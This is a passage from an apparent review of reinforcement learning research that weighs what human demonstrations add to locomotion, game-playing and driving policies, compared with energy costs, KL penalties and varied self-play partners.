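The simplest of their four models moves in a vertical plane and has 18 muscles. The other three move in three dimensions, with 22, 80 and 90 muscles. The same reward applies to all of them:

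r = r_speed − c_effort − c_pain

c_effort = α(t) · a³ + w1 · (u − u_prev)² + w2 · N_active

c_pain = w3 · Σ τ_limit + w4 · Σ F_foot

The speed reward rises until the body reaches 1.2 metres per second, then stays level. That speed is close to the most energy-efficient walking speed for people. In the effort cost, a is muscle activity, u is the signal sent to the muscles, and N_active is the number of muscles active above a threshold. The pain cost adds up the torques that push joints against their limits and the forces on the feet above 1.2 times body weight.

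The weight on the effort cost, α(t), changes during training. A strong effort cost at the start made performance collapse, so the algorithm raises α only after the policy has walked well for some time, and lowers it again if performance drops.

To test robustness, the researchers put policies trained only on flat ground onto ten one-metre tiles with random slopes of up to 5 degrees. They compared the policies with a popular controller based on muscle reflexes, which worked only with the simplest model. They measured the match with human gait as the share of the walking cycle in which the model's movement stayed within one standard deviation of recorded human walking.

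| Model | Controller | Match with human gait | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | Reflexes | 68% | 2.46 m |
| 18 muscles | Reinforcement learning | 67% | 10.42 m |
| 22 muscles | Reinforcement learning | 73% | 5.6 m |
| 90 muscles | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 10.59 m |
| 80 muscles | Reinforcement learning | 43% | not tested |

In the simplest model, policies trained with reinforcement learning were about as human-like as the reflex controller by this measure and walked four times as far on uneven ground. Policies for two of the three-dimensional models averaged about ten metres on a course of tiles that tilted like drawbridges, but the distance varied widely between attempts.

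These results show that a policy can become robust to uneven ground without demonstrations, but not that demonstrations make policies brittle, because the researchers did not train a policy on demonstrations and test it on the same slopes. Comparing the policy with the reflex controller is a weak substitute, because the controller is less flexible than a neural network and so sensitive to its starting position that it would have collapsed from the random starts used in some of the tests.

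Human data also influenced the results. Schumacher and colleagues chose the weights w1 to w4 by comparing the models' gaits with recorded human walking. A few weights contain far less information than a motion recording, and the policy received no human motion data during training. However, the researchers reported the most human-like policy from any point in ten training runs, so the percentages in the table describe the best match they found rather than a typical run. The models also contain a great deal of knowledge about human muscles, bones and joints.

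The researchers tried a constant effort cost, a metabolic energy cost and a reward based on the cost of transport, but none produced a human gait. Some reduced muscle activity, but the movements were further from human walking. The researchers conjecture that "energy minimization is not enough of an incentive for human-like gait" when the learning algorithm is so flexible. Making the hips swing at a set frequency gave stable walking, but it prevented the policy from saving effort and did not look natural. Finding a constraint that ruled out the unwanted solutions took some knowledge of human movement.

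Even the best policies had visible faults. The model with 80 muscles swayed from side to side, and the force of its feet on the ground lacked the two peaks per step that are typical of human walking.

### Walk, trot and bounce from an energy cost

Four-legged robots provide a simpler test, because they have motors rather than muscles and many animals share the same few gaits. Fu and colleagues trained the Unitree A1 with a reward for moving straight ahead at the target speed, a bonus for staying upright and a cost for energy:

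r_energy = −Σ τ · q̇, summed over the 12 motors

Here τ is a motor's torque and q̇ the speed of its joint. The researchers used no recordings and no rules for when each foot should touch the ground. They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, and each produced a different gait. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving one leg at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, moving diagonally opposite legs together. At 1.5 it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. All three gaits also appeared on the real robot.

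Fu and colleagues compared the robot with animals of different sizes by calculating its Froude number, v²/(g·h), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals of similar shape tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values were 0.06 for walking, 0.32 for trotting and 1.11 for bouncing, compared with 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep at the boundaries between gaits. The researchers chose the three speeds, which makes the close match less remarkable. Training determined which gait appeared at each speed, and these gaits were similar to those of sheep and horses.

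In simulation, the learned gaits used 65% less energy per metre than a conventional controller with pre-programmed gaits when walking, 47% less when trotting and 3% less when bouncing. Every policy trained without the energy cost developed the tapping gait. However, all ten policies trained with it on perfectly flat ground learned tilted, unstable gaits. Regular gaits appeared only when the ground was slightly bumpy, so part of the apparent effect of the energy cost comes from training on varied ground.

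The researchers tested robustness by strapping two water bottles weighing a kilogram in total to the robot, twice the largest load in training. It kept its walking and trotting gaits. They did not test bouncing, because the extra weight would have kept the operator from lifting the robot in time if something went wrong. Another policy, trained on rougher ground with loads of up to 6 kilograms, crossed rocks and loose planks with irregular steps instead of a fixed gait. These tests show that the policies can handle extra weight and rough ground, but they include no success rates and no other policy for comparison. Some of the robustness probably comes from an extra network that estimated conditions such as load and friction while the robots moved.

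Demonstrations did help in this study, although they came from a machine. When the researchers trained a single policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, even at speeds where trotting wastes energy. They solved this by having the new policy imitate the three existing ones early in training, then fading out the imitation. Rajeswaran and colleagues did something similar with human recordings. The demonstrations contained only what an energy cost and practice had already produced, so their benefit fits the exploration explanation.

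When trained with dog recordings, the same robot paced at 0.8 metres per second, moving both legs on one side together, but when trained with a penalty on energy use, it trotted at 0.9 metres per second. Fu and colleagues argue that imitating an animal may look realistic without being the most efficient way for a particular robot to move. The two studies measured energy differently, so their figures don't establish which gait uses less energy.

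### Testing an energy cost on rough ground

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) isolated the energy cost more carefully. They trained another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to cross stairs, slopes and platforms, and removed one part of the design at a time. Most versions had 12 training runs each.

The reward has only two parts, a bonus for following the commanded speed and a penalty for mechanical power. The penalty increases gradually during training. The policy also receives a height map of the ground around the robot. The design handles limits on torque, joint speed and body tilt separately from the two reward terms. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm treats the attempt as having a probability δ of ending at that step, and δ grows with the size of the violation. If δ is 0.2, the policy keeps 80% of the reward for that step, and later rewards also count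 for less.

The table shows the policy's cost of transport on flat ground, the terrain difficulty it reached in training, and how often it broke the limit it violated most.

| Version | Cost of transport | Terrain level | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
| Without energy cost | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| With added gait rules | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |
| Without operating limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
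| Conventional hand-written reward | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

Adding the energy cost reduced the cost of transport by 76%, from 1.18 to 0.28, and changed the gait from bounding to trotting. In simulation, the policy reached somewhat easier terrain than without it, as one would expect if the energy cost excluded some useful movements that use a lot of energy.

The ranking reversed on the real robot, which ran each policy five times on each of two obstacle courses with ramps and platforms. The policy with the energy cost completed nine of its ten runs, while the one without completed three. This is probably because the bounding robot spent about a quarter of its time with no foot on the ground, which made it sensitive to small timing errors. When Kordos and colleagues delayed the robot's commands by 20 milliseconds in simulation, the bounding policy's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres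 per second, while the trotting policy's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

This strongly supports the narrowing explanation of robustness. The two policies differed only in the energy cost, which contained no information about how animals move, and the constrained policy performed much better in conditions that the simulator did not reproduce. There were few real runs, but the delay test supports the same conclusion and suggests a reason for it.

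The other rows show that the choice of constraint matters. Rules about how long each foot should stay in the air and how many feet should touch the ground made the gait less efficient and the robot worse at crossing rough terrain. With an energy cost but no operating limits, the policy exploited the simulator and had the highest cost of transport. An energy cost can also reduce robustness if the robot can't see the terrain ahead. Without the height map, the policy reached only level 1.4 and learned to hold one leg far in front to feel for obstacles.

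Both *LoComposition* and the dog study used a hand-written reward from the same earlier work as a baseline. Relative to that baseline, *LoComposition*'s energy cost reduced the cost of transport by 56%, while the dog recordings reduced it by 21% to 32%. The comparison is rough because the robots, terrain and measures of energy differed, but it doesn't suggest that recordings are needed for efficiency. *LoComposition* doesn't show that its gait was natural, beyond being a trot. The robot trotted at every speed, without the gait changes that Fu and colleagues observed.

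### Keeping the style reward for some gaits and not others

Unlike an energy cost, which discourages wasteful movements, a style reward discourages movements that differ from the recordings. This becomes a problem if the robot needs to move more forcefully than anything in them. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AMP only where this is unlikely. The researchers trained a two-legged robot with 12 joints to perform five gaits. They used AMP with human recordings for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running or jumping.

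For each gait, they multiply the AMP style reward by α and combine it with the task reward:

r = (1 − β) · α · r_style + β · r_task

For walking, the style reward can therefore contribute at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per step. The limit is three times as high for goose-stepping, where the straight-legged style is the goal. The table gives the settings and results.

| Gait | α | β | Estimated success | Steps to converge | Posture measure |
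|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 95% | 2,500 | 2.3 |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 97% | 2,500 | 1.2 |
| Stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 85% | 5,200 | 0.95 |
| Running | 0 | 1 | 96% | 3,000 | 1.3 |
| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 83% | 3,000 | 8.6 |

All five policies also worked on the real robot. But the table can't show whether AMP helped or hurt, because it compares different gaits. Wu and colleagues state in their abstract that selective AMP outperformed uniform AMP on all five gaits, but they don't report results for any gait both with and without AMP. Their training curves show goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it. They argue that AMP would turn running into something like a fast walk. This is plausible, since recordings of slower movement would give a running robot little style reward, but it remains a conjecture until someone trains the same running policy with and without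 AMP.

All five gaits follow joint patterns that the researchers wrote by hand, so even the running and jumping policies, which were trained without AMP, were not left to find their own style. For walking and running, the pattern is a sine wave that sets when each hip and knee bends. Its cycle lasts 0.8 seconds for walking and 0.4 for running. The jumping pattern lasts four seconds and has separate phases for squatting, take-off, flight, landing and standing. A large part of the reward depends on following these patterns. The study therefore compares human recordings plus a hand-written pattern with a hand-written pattern alone, and the pattern already contains an engineer's knowledge of how people run and jump.

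### What recordings add to human-likeness

If a style reward works mainly by narrowing the range of possible motions, its examples should not have to come from a living creature. In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) took them from a very simple walker, a single mass on two springy legs, which they trained to move at 4 metres per second. A classifier similar to AMP's then compared a full humanoid with this walker, using only body height and foot positions.

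The humanoid lifted its feet more clearly and moved more symmetrically than one trained on speed alone. Its average error, measured against the simple walker, was 44% lower. This is evidence that a style reward can improve a gait without recorded motion. However, some reduction in error was to be expected because the reward encouraged similarity to the same walker. Liu and Lau did not measure how closely the gait matched human movement or test the policy under new conditions.

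*RuN* provides the missing comparison with human movement. Li and colleagues trained a motion generator on 400 sequences of people walking and running. It generates a pose for a humanoid robot at each moment, and the policy learns only a correction to that pose. They measured human-likeness by the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of motion features with those of human recordings. A lower distance means the motion is more human-like.

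| Method | Distance from human motion | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-only baseline | 3.87 | 0.273 |
| AMP | 2.82 | 0.290 |
| *RuN* without its motion generator | 2.66 | 0.276 |
| *RuN* | 0.88 | 0.287 |

Without the generator, the policy had no human movement to follow, but it was still penalized for jerky actions, sliding feet and energy use, among other things. It came slightly closer to human motion than AMP, which uses a classifier trained on human recordings. AMP was a rival method in this study and might have done better with more tuning. Even so, the result suggests that some of the human-likeness people credit to recordings comes from penalizing jerky and wasteful movement.

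Restoring the generator cut the remaining distance by two thirds, with only a small increase in speed error. The prior explanation predicts this result for human-likeness. General constraints can make a gait smooth and energy-efficient, but many such gaits are not human. The muscle-model results also fit this pattern, since the most complex bodies matched human walking for only about half of the gait cycle, even after the researchers tuned the weights against human data.

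The best evidence favours narrowing the claim that human demonstrations improve robustness. *LoComposition* found that adding an energy cost alone was enough to turn a robot that usually failed on real obstacles into one that usually succeeded. None of the studies of style rewards tested the same policy with and without recordings under new physical conditions, so recordings might still add robustness that an energy cost does not. The clearest advantage of recordings is in movements that serve no physical purpose, such as the approach to a hand clap. An energy cost favours the direct path, which 94% of the judges found less natural.

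## Penalties for leaving human play in board games and Diplomacy

Human game players have habits that an agent doesn't learn from reward alone. When several players have to coordinate, an agent that doesn't share the others' habits can do badly even if its strategy is sound. Researchers have studied this by varying the weight λ of a KL penalty for departing from policies cloned from human games.

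### How the penalty changes each move

Let τ(a) be the anchor's probability of action a, and let Q(a) be the action's value, meaning the average result that follows it. The policy π should maximize

J = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

while its probabilities add up to 1. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't increase J. The derivative of J must therefore have the same value c for every action:

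Q(a) − λ · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ = c

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ) over all actions b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the anchor with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value.

Suppose a player has three possible moves, and the one people play least is the best.

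| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Value | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Best policy, λ = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Best policy, λ = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

At λ = 0.1, the third move's advantage of 0.10 over the first multiplies its relative probability by e, or about 2.7, which doesn't outweigh the anchor's 14-to-1 preference for the first move. At λ = 0.01, the same advantage multiplies it by e^10, or about 22,000. The two moves are equally likely when λ · ln 14 = 0.10, or λ ≈ 0.038.

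If the anchor never takes an action, τ(a) is zero and so is π(a), however valuable the action is. Neural networks seldom give a legal move a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability can have nearly the same effect. A one-in-a-million move needs an advantage of λ · ln(1,000,000), or 13.8λ, to become as likely as a move the anchor is almost certain to play. At λ = 0.1 this advantage is 1.38, more than the difference between losing (0) and winning (1), so a penalty this strong can rule out an excellent move just because people don't play it. At λ = 0.01 it is only 0.14.

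### Stronger play that still looks human

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested penalties of different strengths in four games. The program applied the penalty while choosing a move, not while its networks were training.

In chess and Go they used tree search, which explores possible continuations and puts extra weight on moves that are more probable under the anchor. This has roughly the effect of a KL penalty, but with the anchor first in the divergence, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly. A constant controls how strongly the anchor influences the search.

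For chess, the anchor was a Maia model trained on games by players rated around 1900. It predicted 53.2% of such players' moves alone and 54.3% with a search moderately guided by the anchor. Accuracy fell to 52.4% when the search followed the anchor less closely. In Go, the same changes raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%, then lowered it to 57.1%. With some settings, the search beat the anchor in over 90% of games and also predicted human moves better. Search probably improves prediction because good players look ahead, which a cloned network does poorly. In chess, the improvement was 1.1 percentage points for players rated around 1900 but only 0.2 for those rated around 1100.

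The third game was Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can support another player's unit, and players usually need such help to make progress. Researchers often use the no-press version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of those squares for all players. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

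A move's value in Diplomacy depends on what the other players do at the same time, so the algorithm repeatedly adjusts every player's policy in response to the others' choices and applies the penalty each time. The table shows how one penalized agent scored against six copies of the anchor.

| Penalty λ | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| None | 46.5% |

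At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the anchor did and scored well above 14.3%. At λ = 0.001, it was both stronger and more human-like than the same search without a penalty. This benefit may depend on having human-like opponents. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the agent with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9% and the best unpenalized agent scored 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

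Hanabi, the fourth game, is fully cooperative. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to play the cards of each colour in order. The maximum score is 25. Jacob and colleagues trained an anchor policy to imitate the play in about 236,000 two-player games, then had both players search for better moves using the formula above. Values in Hanabi cover a wider range, so the useful settings of λ are larger.

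| Penalty λ | Human moves predicted | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Anchor alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

The anchor scored low partly because it sampled moves according to their probabilities. When it always chose its most likely move, it scored 19.7, and the best penalized search under the same rule scored 23.7.

A mild penalty gave a better score than no penalty, even though the agent's partner was a copy of itself. The search assumes that the partner plays like the anchor. If both players search without a penalty, both depart from the anchor, and each misjudges the other's next moves. The penalty keeps both closer to what the other expects. Any anchor that both players know could have a similar effect, so human knowledge may not be necessary. The scores also don't measure how well the agents would play with people.

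### Why conventions need human data

Whether an agent needs human data depends partly on the kind of game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, contrast games such as chess with games that involve cooperation.

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, some policy is guaranteed to at least break even on average against any opponent. Well-designed self-play algorithms approach such a policy given enough practice. Knowing how people play might help an agent beat them by more, but the guarantee holds without that knowledge.

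Cooperation has no such guarantee, because several ways of playing can work equally well as long as everyone uses the same one. Two people who meet in a corridor, for example, can both step to their left or both step to their right. Self-play will settle on one of these, but both earn the same reward, so more self-play can't show which one other people use.

If a game has k independent choices like this, and self-play settles each at random, an agent matches a particular group's conventions on all of them with probability (1/2)^k, or about one in a thousand for ten choices. Language is an extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play agents with a free channel for messages would almost certainly not end up using English.

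This gives human data a more specific role than the prior explanation does. The recordings have to come from the people the agent will play with, but they need not show better strategies than a machine would find. Another constraint, such as a penalty on energy use, could also make an agent settle on one convention, but that convention would match the human one only by chance.

### Go without human games

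Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play should be enough. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. With the same kind of search, the human-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours.

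The human-trained network still predicted professional moves better, getting 54.3% correct compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero and 51.3% for a larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. AlphaGo Zero had evidently rediscovered much of human Go through self-play alone. It found common corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor variations that nobody had known. It also predicted the winners of professional games better than the human-trained network, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207.

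This comparison is between self-play and imitation, so it doesn't show what human data adds to reinforcement learning. A match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master is a closer test of that. Master used a similar algorithm and network design, but also human games and hand-made input features. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. Because the programs differed in more than their use of human games, the result can't establish that those games made Master worse. But Master had beaten the best human players 60–0, so the result does show that an agent can be far stronger than they are without using human games.

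### StarCraft and the difficulty of finding a strategy

StarCraft II is also a two-player contest, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, depended heavily on human data. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, with about 10^26 possible actions at each step. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it has to build them and learn to use them before they help. Random exploration is very unlikely to complete the thousands of steps this takes.

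Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, started reinforcement learning from that policy, and applied a KL penalty to keep later policies near it. They also sampled strategies from the recordings, such as the order of a player's first 20 buildings and units, and sometimes rewarded the agent for following them. The table shows the agent's rating as they added these uses of the human games one at a time.

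| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloned policy, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 1,020 |
| With the KL penalty as well | 1,400 |
| With rewards for human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" bot has 418. The agent without human data was therefore extremely weak. Reinforcement learning raised the clone's rating by 464 points with the KL penalty, but by only 84 without it. The *Minecraft* agent described earlier also stopped making progress without such a penalty. In both cases, the penalty seems to have preserved skills that the agent would need later.

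These results fit the exploration explanation. Self-play could in principle find a strong policy without human data, but it did not come close to one in the training it was given. The tests covered one map and one pairing of the game's three races, and limited training to 10 billion steps. The opponents used for the ratings had also been trained with human data, which may have favoured agents that had already seen human strategies. The full program was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, and the cloned policy above 84%.

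### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is difficult both because a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders and because success depends on coordinating with others. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) separated these two problems by training an agent called DORA, without human data, on both a two-player version and the full game.

On each turn, DORA's network proposes a small set of candidate actions for every player. An algorithm then searches for an approximate equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player would gain by changing only their own, and the network learns to propose the actions that the equilibrium uses. The algorithm finds new actions by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in a good candidate. This works much better than trying random combinations, because a small change to a good action is more likely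 to be good.

In the two-player version, DORA solved the exploration problem without any demonstrations and averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. In the full game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier agent that adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games, and a human-started agent, which used reinforcement learning like DORA's but began with networks trained on human games.

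| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below the equal share of 14.3% when playing with six SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse with six DORAs, which suggests that DORA isn't simply a weak player. Each agent may have learned to cooperate with players like itself. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so an agent that expects a different unit to lead the attack wastes its support.

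Two DORA agents from separate training runs couldn't cooperate either. When one played against six copies of the other, it scored only 3% to 8%. This is good evidence for the convention argument, because the agents had the same algorithm and reward, and neither used human data.

The agent that started from human play did much better among SearchBots, but that start was not enough to keep it human-like. The researchers got their best results when they stopped training early and did not update the human-trained network that proposed moves in the training games. Even then, Jacob and colleagues found that the agent predicted only 37.8% of human orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

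### Human-like partners in training

The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, kept a KL penalty throughout self-play. People differ in how closely they follow common habits, so instead of fixing the penalty's weight, λ, its training algorithm drew a value for each player on each iteration of the search. With a higher λ, a player acts more like the human anchor and concentrates less on winning.

When Diplodocus chooses its own move in a real game, it assumes that the other players have a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it uses 0.0001 for itself. By the formula above, an action 1,000 times less likely than another under the anchor then needs an advantage of only 0.0007 to become equally likely, so the penalty barely restricts the agent's own choice directly. The agent mainly uses the human data to predict how other players are likely to act and to estimate what positions are worth when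 people are playing them.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested several agents in seven-player games, drawing the players at random from a pool of programs. Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point.

| Agent | Use of human data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and fixed proposals in training games | 20% |
| BRBot | Trained against the cloned policy | 18% |
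| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty throughout, larger λ | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty throughout, smaller λ | 29% |

Starting from human play helped little, but keeping the simulated players close to human behaviour helped a great deal. Differences in search could explain part of the gap, but agents without a penalty for leaving human play still did far worse against six human-like bots when all the agents used the same search during play. The agents without the penalty also got worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

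BRBot trained against simulated opponents that made all the blunders of a cloned policy, so it learned to exploit mistakes that real players make less often. Its results show that a realistic model of people can still be too weak to train against. Diplodocus trained with simulated players that had human habits but also looked ahead.

Four agents then played 50 games each in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and ranked third, BRBot averaged 23% and ranked sixth, and DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

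The agents' standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

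This is the best evidence so far that human data can make a policy more robust, meaning better able to cope with partners and opponents it has not met. It also supports the convention argument over the idea that any narrowing of the policy helps. DORA's conventions were narrow enough to exclude outsiders, but they were the wrong ones for playing with people. Training Diplodocus with an anchor cloned from DORA's games would test this further. If the convention argument is right, Diplodocus would then do badly with people, even if the anchor were a strong player.

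### Varied artificial partners in a shared kitchen

Studies using the simplified *Overcooked* game that Knott and colleagues used have found evidence both for and against training with human data. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data played very well with themselves but much worse with a model trained to imitate human players. It proposed training agents with such a model as their partner instead.

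Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that varied artificial partners could do better. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random settings, so they can arrive at different conventions. It saves each agent at the start of training, at half its final score and at the end, which gives 96 partners of varying skill. It then trains a new agent to work with all of them. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

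FCP agents needed to train with partners of varying skill. When paired with a stand-in cloned from human play, they averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 if they had trained with just the fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Agents that train only with experts evidently learn little about how to play with a partner that is slow or makes mistakes.

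The researchers then recruited 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. When paired with people, FCP agents delivered more soup than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a cloned human partner. People also preferred FCP agents to all three. Agents trained with the human clone still did better than self-play agents, so human data helped compared with having no variety.

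FCP agents also used cooking pots more like people than the other agents did. In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally, with a difference of 0.14 on a scale where 1 means using only one pot. The difference was 0.11 for FCP, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. This is only one habit, but FCP became more human-like in it by adapting to varied partners, without any human recordings.

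The comparison put human data at a disadvantage, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games for each of five kitchens and used half of that data to train the cloned partner. FCP therefore had 96 varied partners, while the agent it was compared with had one, based on very little play. The result shows that varied partners can help more than a small amount of human data. It doesn't show how FCP would compare with an agent trained alongside clones of many different people, an approach that Strouse and colleagues suggest exploring. Knott and colleagues had already found that training with several cloned partners made agents more robust with unfamiliar simulated partners.

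Training with varied artificial partners works only if they happen to include what people do. Suppose a kitchen has three independent two-way conventions, and each training run settles them at random. There are eight combinations, and the chance that 32 runs all miss a given person's combination is (7/8)^32, or 1.4%. With ten conventions, there are 1,024 combinations and the chance is 97%. A flexible agent might still cope by learning to handle each convention separately, but Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games could require an unrealistic number of partners. This may be why artificial variety did well in a small kitchen, while researchers turned to human data for Diplomacy.

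People may also want something that the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a person who dislikes onions makes tomato soup. FCP's partners learn from the reward, so they all make onion soup, and the agent trained with them ruins the person's tomato soup. More training runs would not fix this, because the partners would still learn from the same reward. According to the paper, the artificial partners need varied preferences as well as varied conventions.

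*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a more deliberate way to produce variety than changing random settings. It trains partners to work badly with one another so that they have to develop different conventions. In a study with people, CoMeDi was the only agent to beat the average score that participants achieved with an expert human partner, though the evidence was marginal (p = 0.045). People in the study followed several conventions, so a single human-like partner would not have been enough.

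Training can also combine human data with varied simulated partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes GAMMA, which trains a model on simulated play to generate partners and can then adjust the model using a small amount of human play. The simulated partners provide a wide range of behaviour, and the human games indicate which parts of it matter most.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

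Superhuman self-play Go programs can lose to odd strategies that a competent human player could easily handle. When Bakhtin and colleagues ran an adversarial test on DORA in two-player Diplomacy in 2021, the best attacker won 90.5% of the time, even though DORA had beaten top human players. The theoretical guarantee for zero-sum games applies to an exact equilibrium, and DORA was evidently some way from one.

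None of the experiments above trained attackers against matched agents with and without human data, so they can't show whether human data helps against such attacks. It might, since people don't fall for some of these tricks. AlphaStar gives some reason to doubt it, because its agents started from human play and had a KL penalty, yet Vinyals and colleagues still trained dedicated opponents throughout to expose their weaknesses. They also note that AlphaStar's ranking against people doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated games.

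A penalty for leaving human play can weaken the theoretical guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, their algorithm approaches an approximate equilibrium, with a bound on the error that grows in proportion to λ, the weight of the penalty. A policy held close to human play may keep human weaknesses that an unpenalized policy would learn to avoid.

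## Driving policies with little or no human data

A self-driving car shares the road with people who already have their own conventions, which makes driving more like Diplomacy than Go. By the convention argument, a policy trained only with copies of itself should struggle in human traffic. But engineers can write many of the rules of the road into the reward, and several groups have tried this in place of human demonstrations.

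### Self-play with a detailed reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 per scene. The simulator randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored its eight synthetic maps.

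Agents gained reward for reaching their destinations, avoiding collisions, staying near the centre of the lane and pointing along it, and lost reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too hard or too abruptly. Each agent had its own random weights for these rewards and penalties, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Because no agent could see another's weights, each had to learn to cope with all of these styles. The varied partners in *Overcooked* served the same purpose, but their variety came from separate training runs.

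The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use maps of real streets it had never seen. On one of these, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or 0.4%, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The other cars in these tests followed rules, although the researchers describe the policy as driving among humans. In Waymax, the other cars took routes recorded from real drivers, but a rule set their speed. The results are good evidence that the policy is robust to new maps and new rule-based traffic, but not that it is robust to human drivers.

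A policy trained with little or no human driving data still relies on human knowledge, because an engineer who rewards the car for staying in its lane and stopping at red lights gives it much of what it might otherwise learn from recordings of human drivers.

*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used most of the same reward terms, added a penalty for changing lanes too often, and then converted the self-play policy into one that drives from camera images. The self-play policy received the exact positions of roads and cars, and a second network learned to produce the same action probabilities from photographs of the same scenes. The 1.83 million photographs, covering about 51 hours, came from recordings of human driving, but training did not use the drivers' actions.

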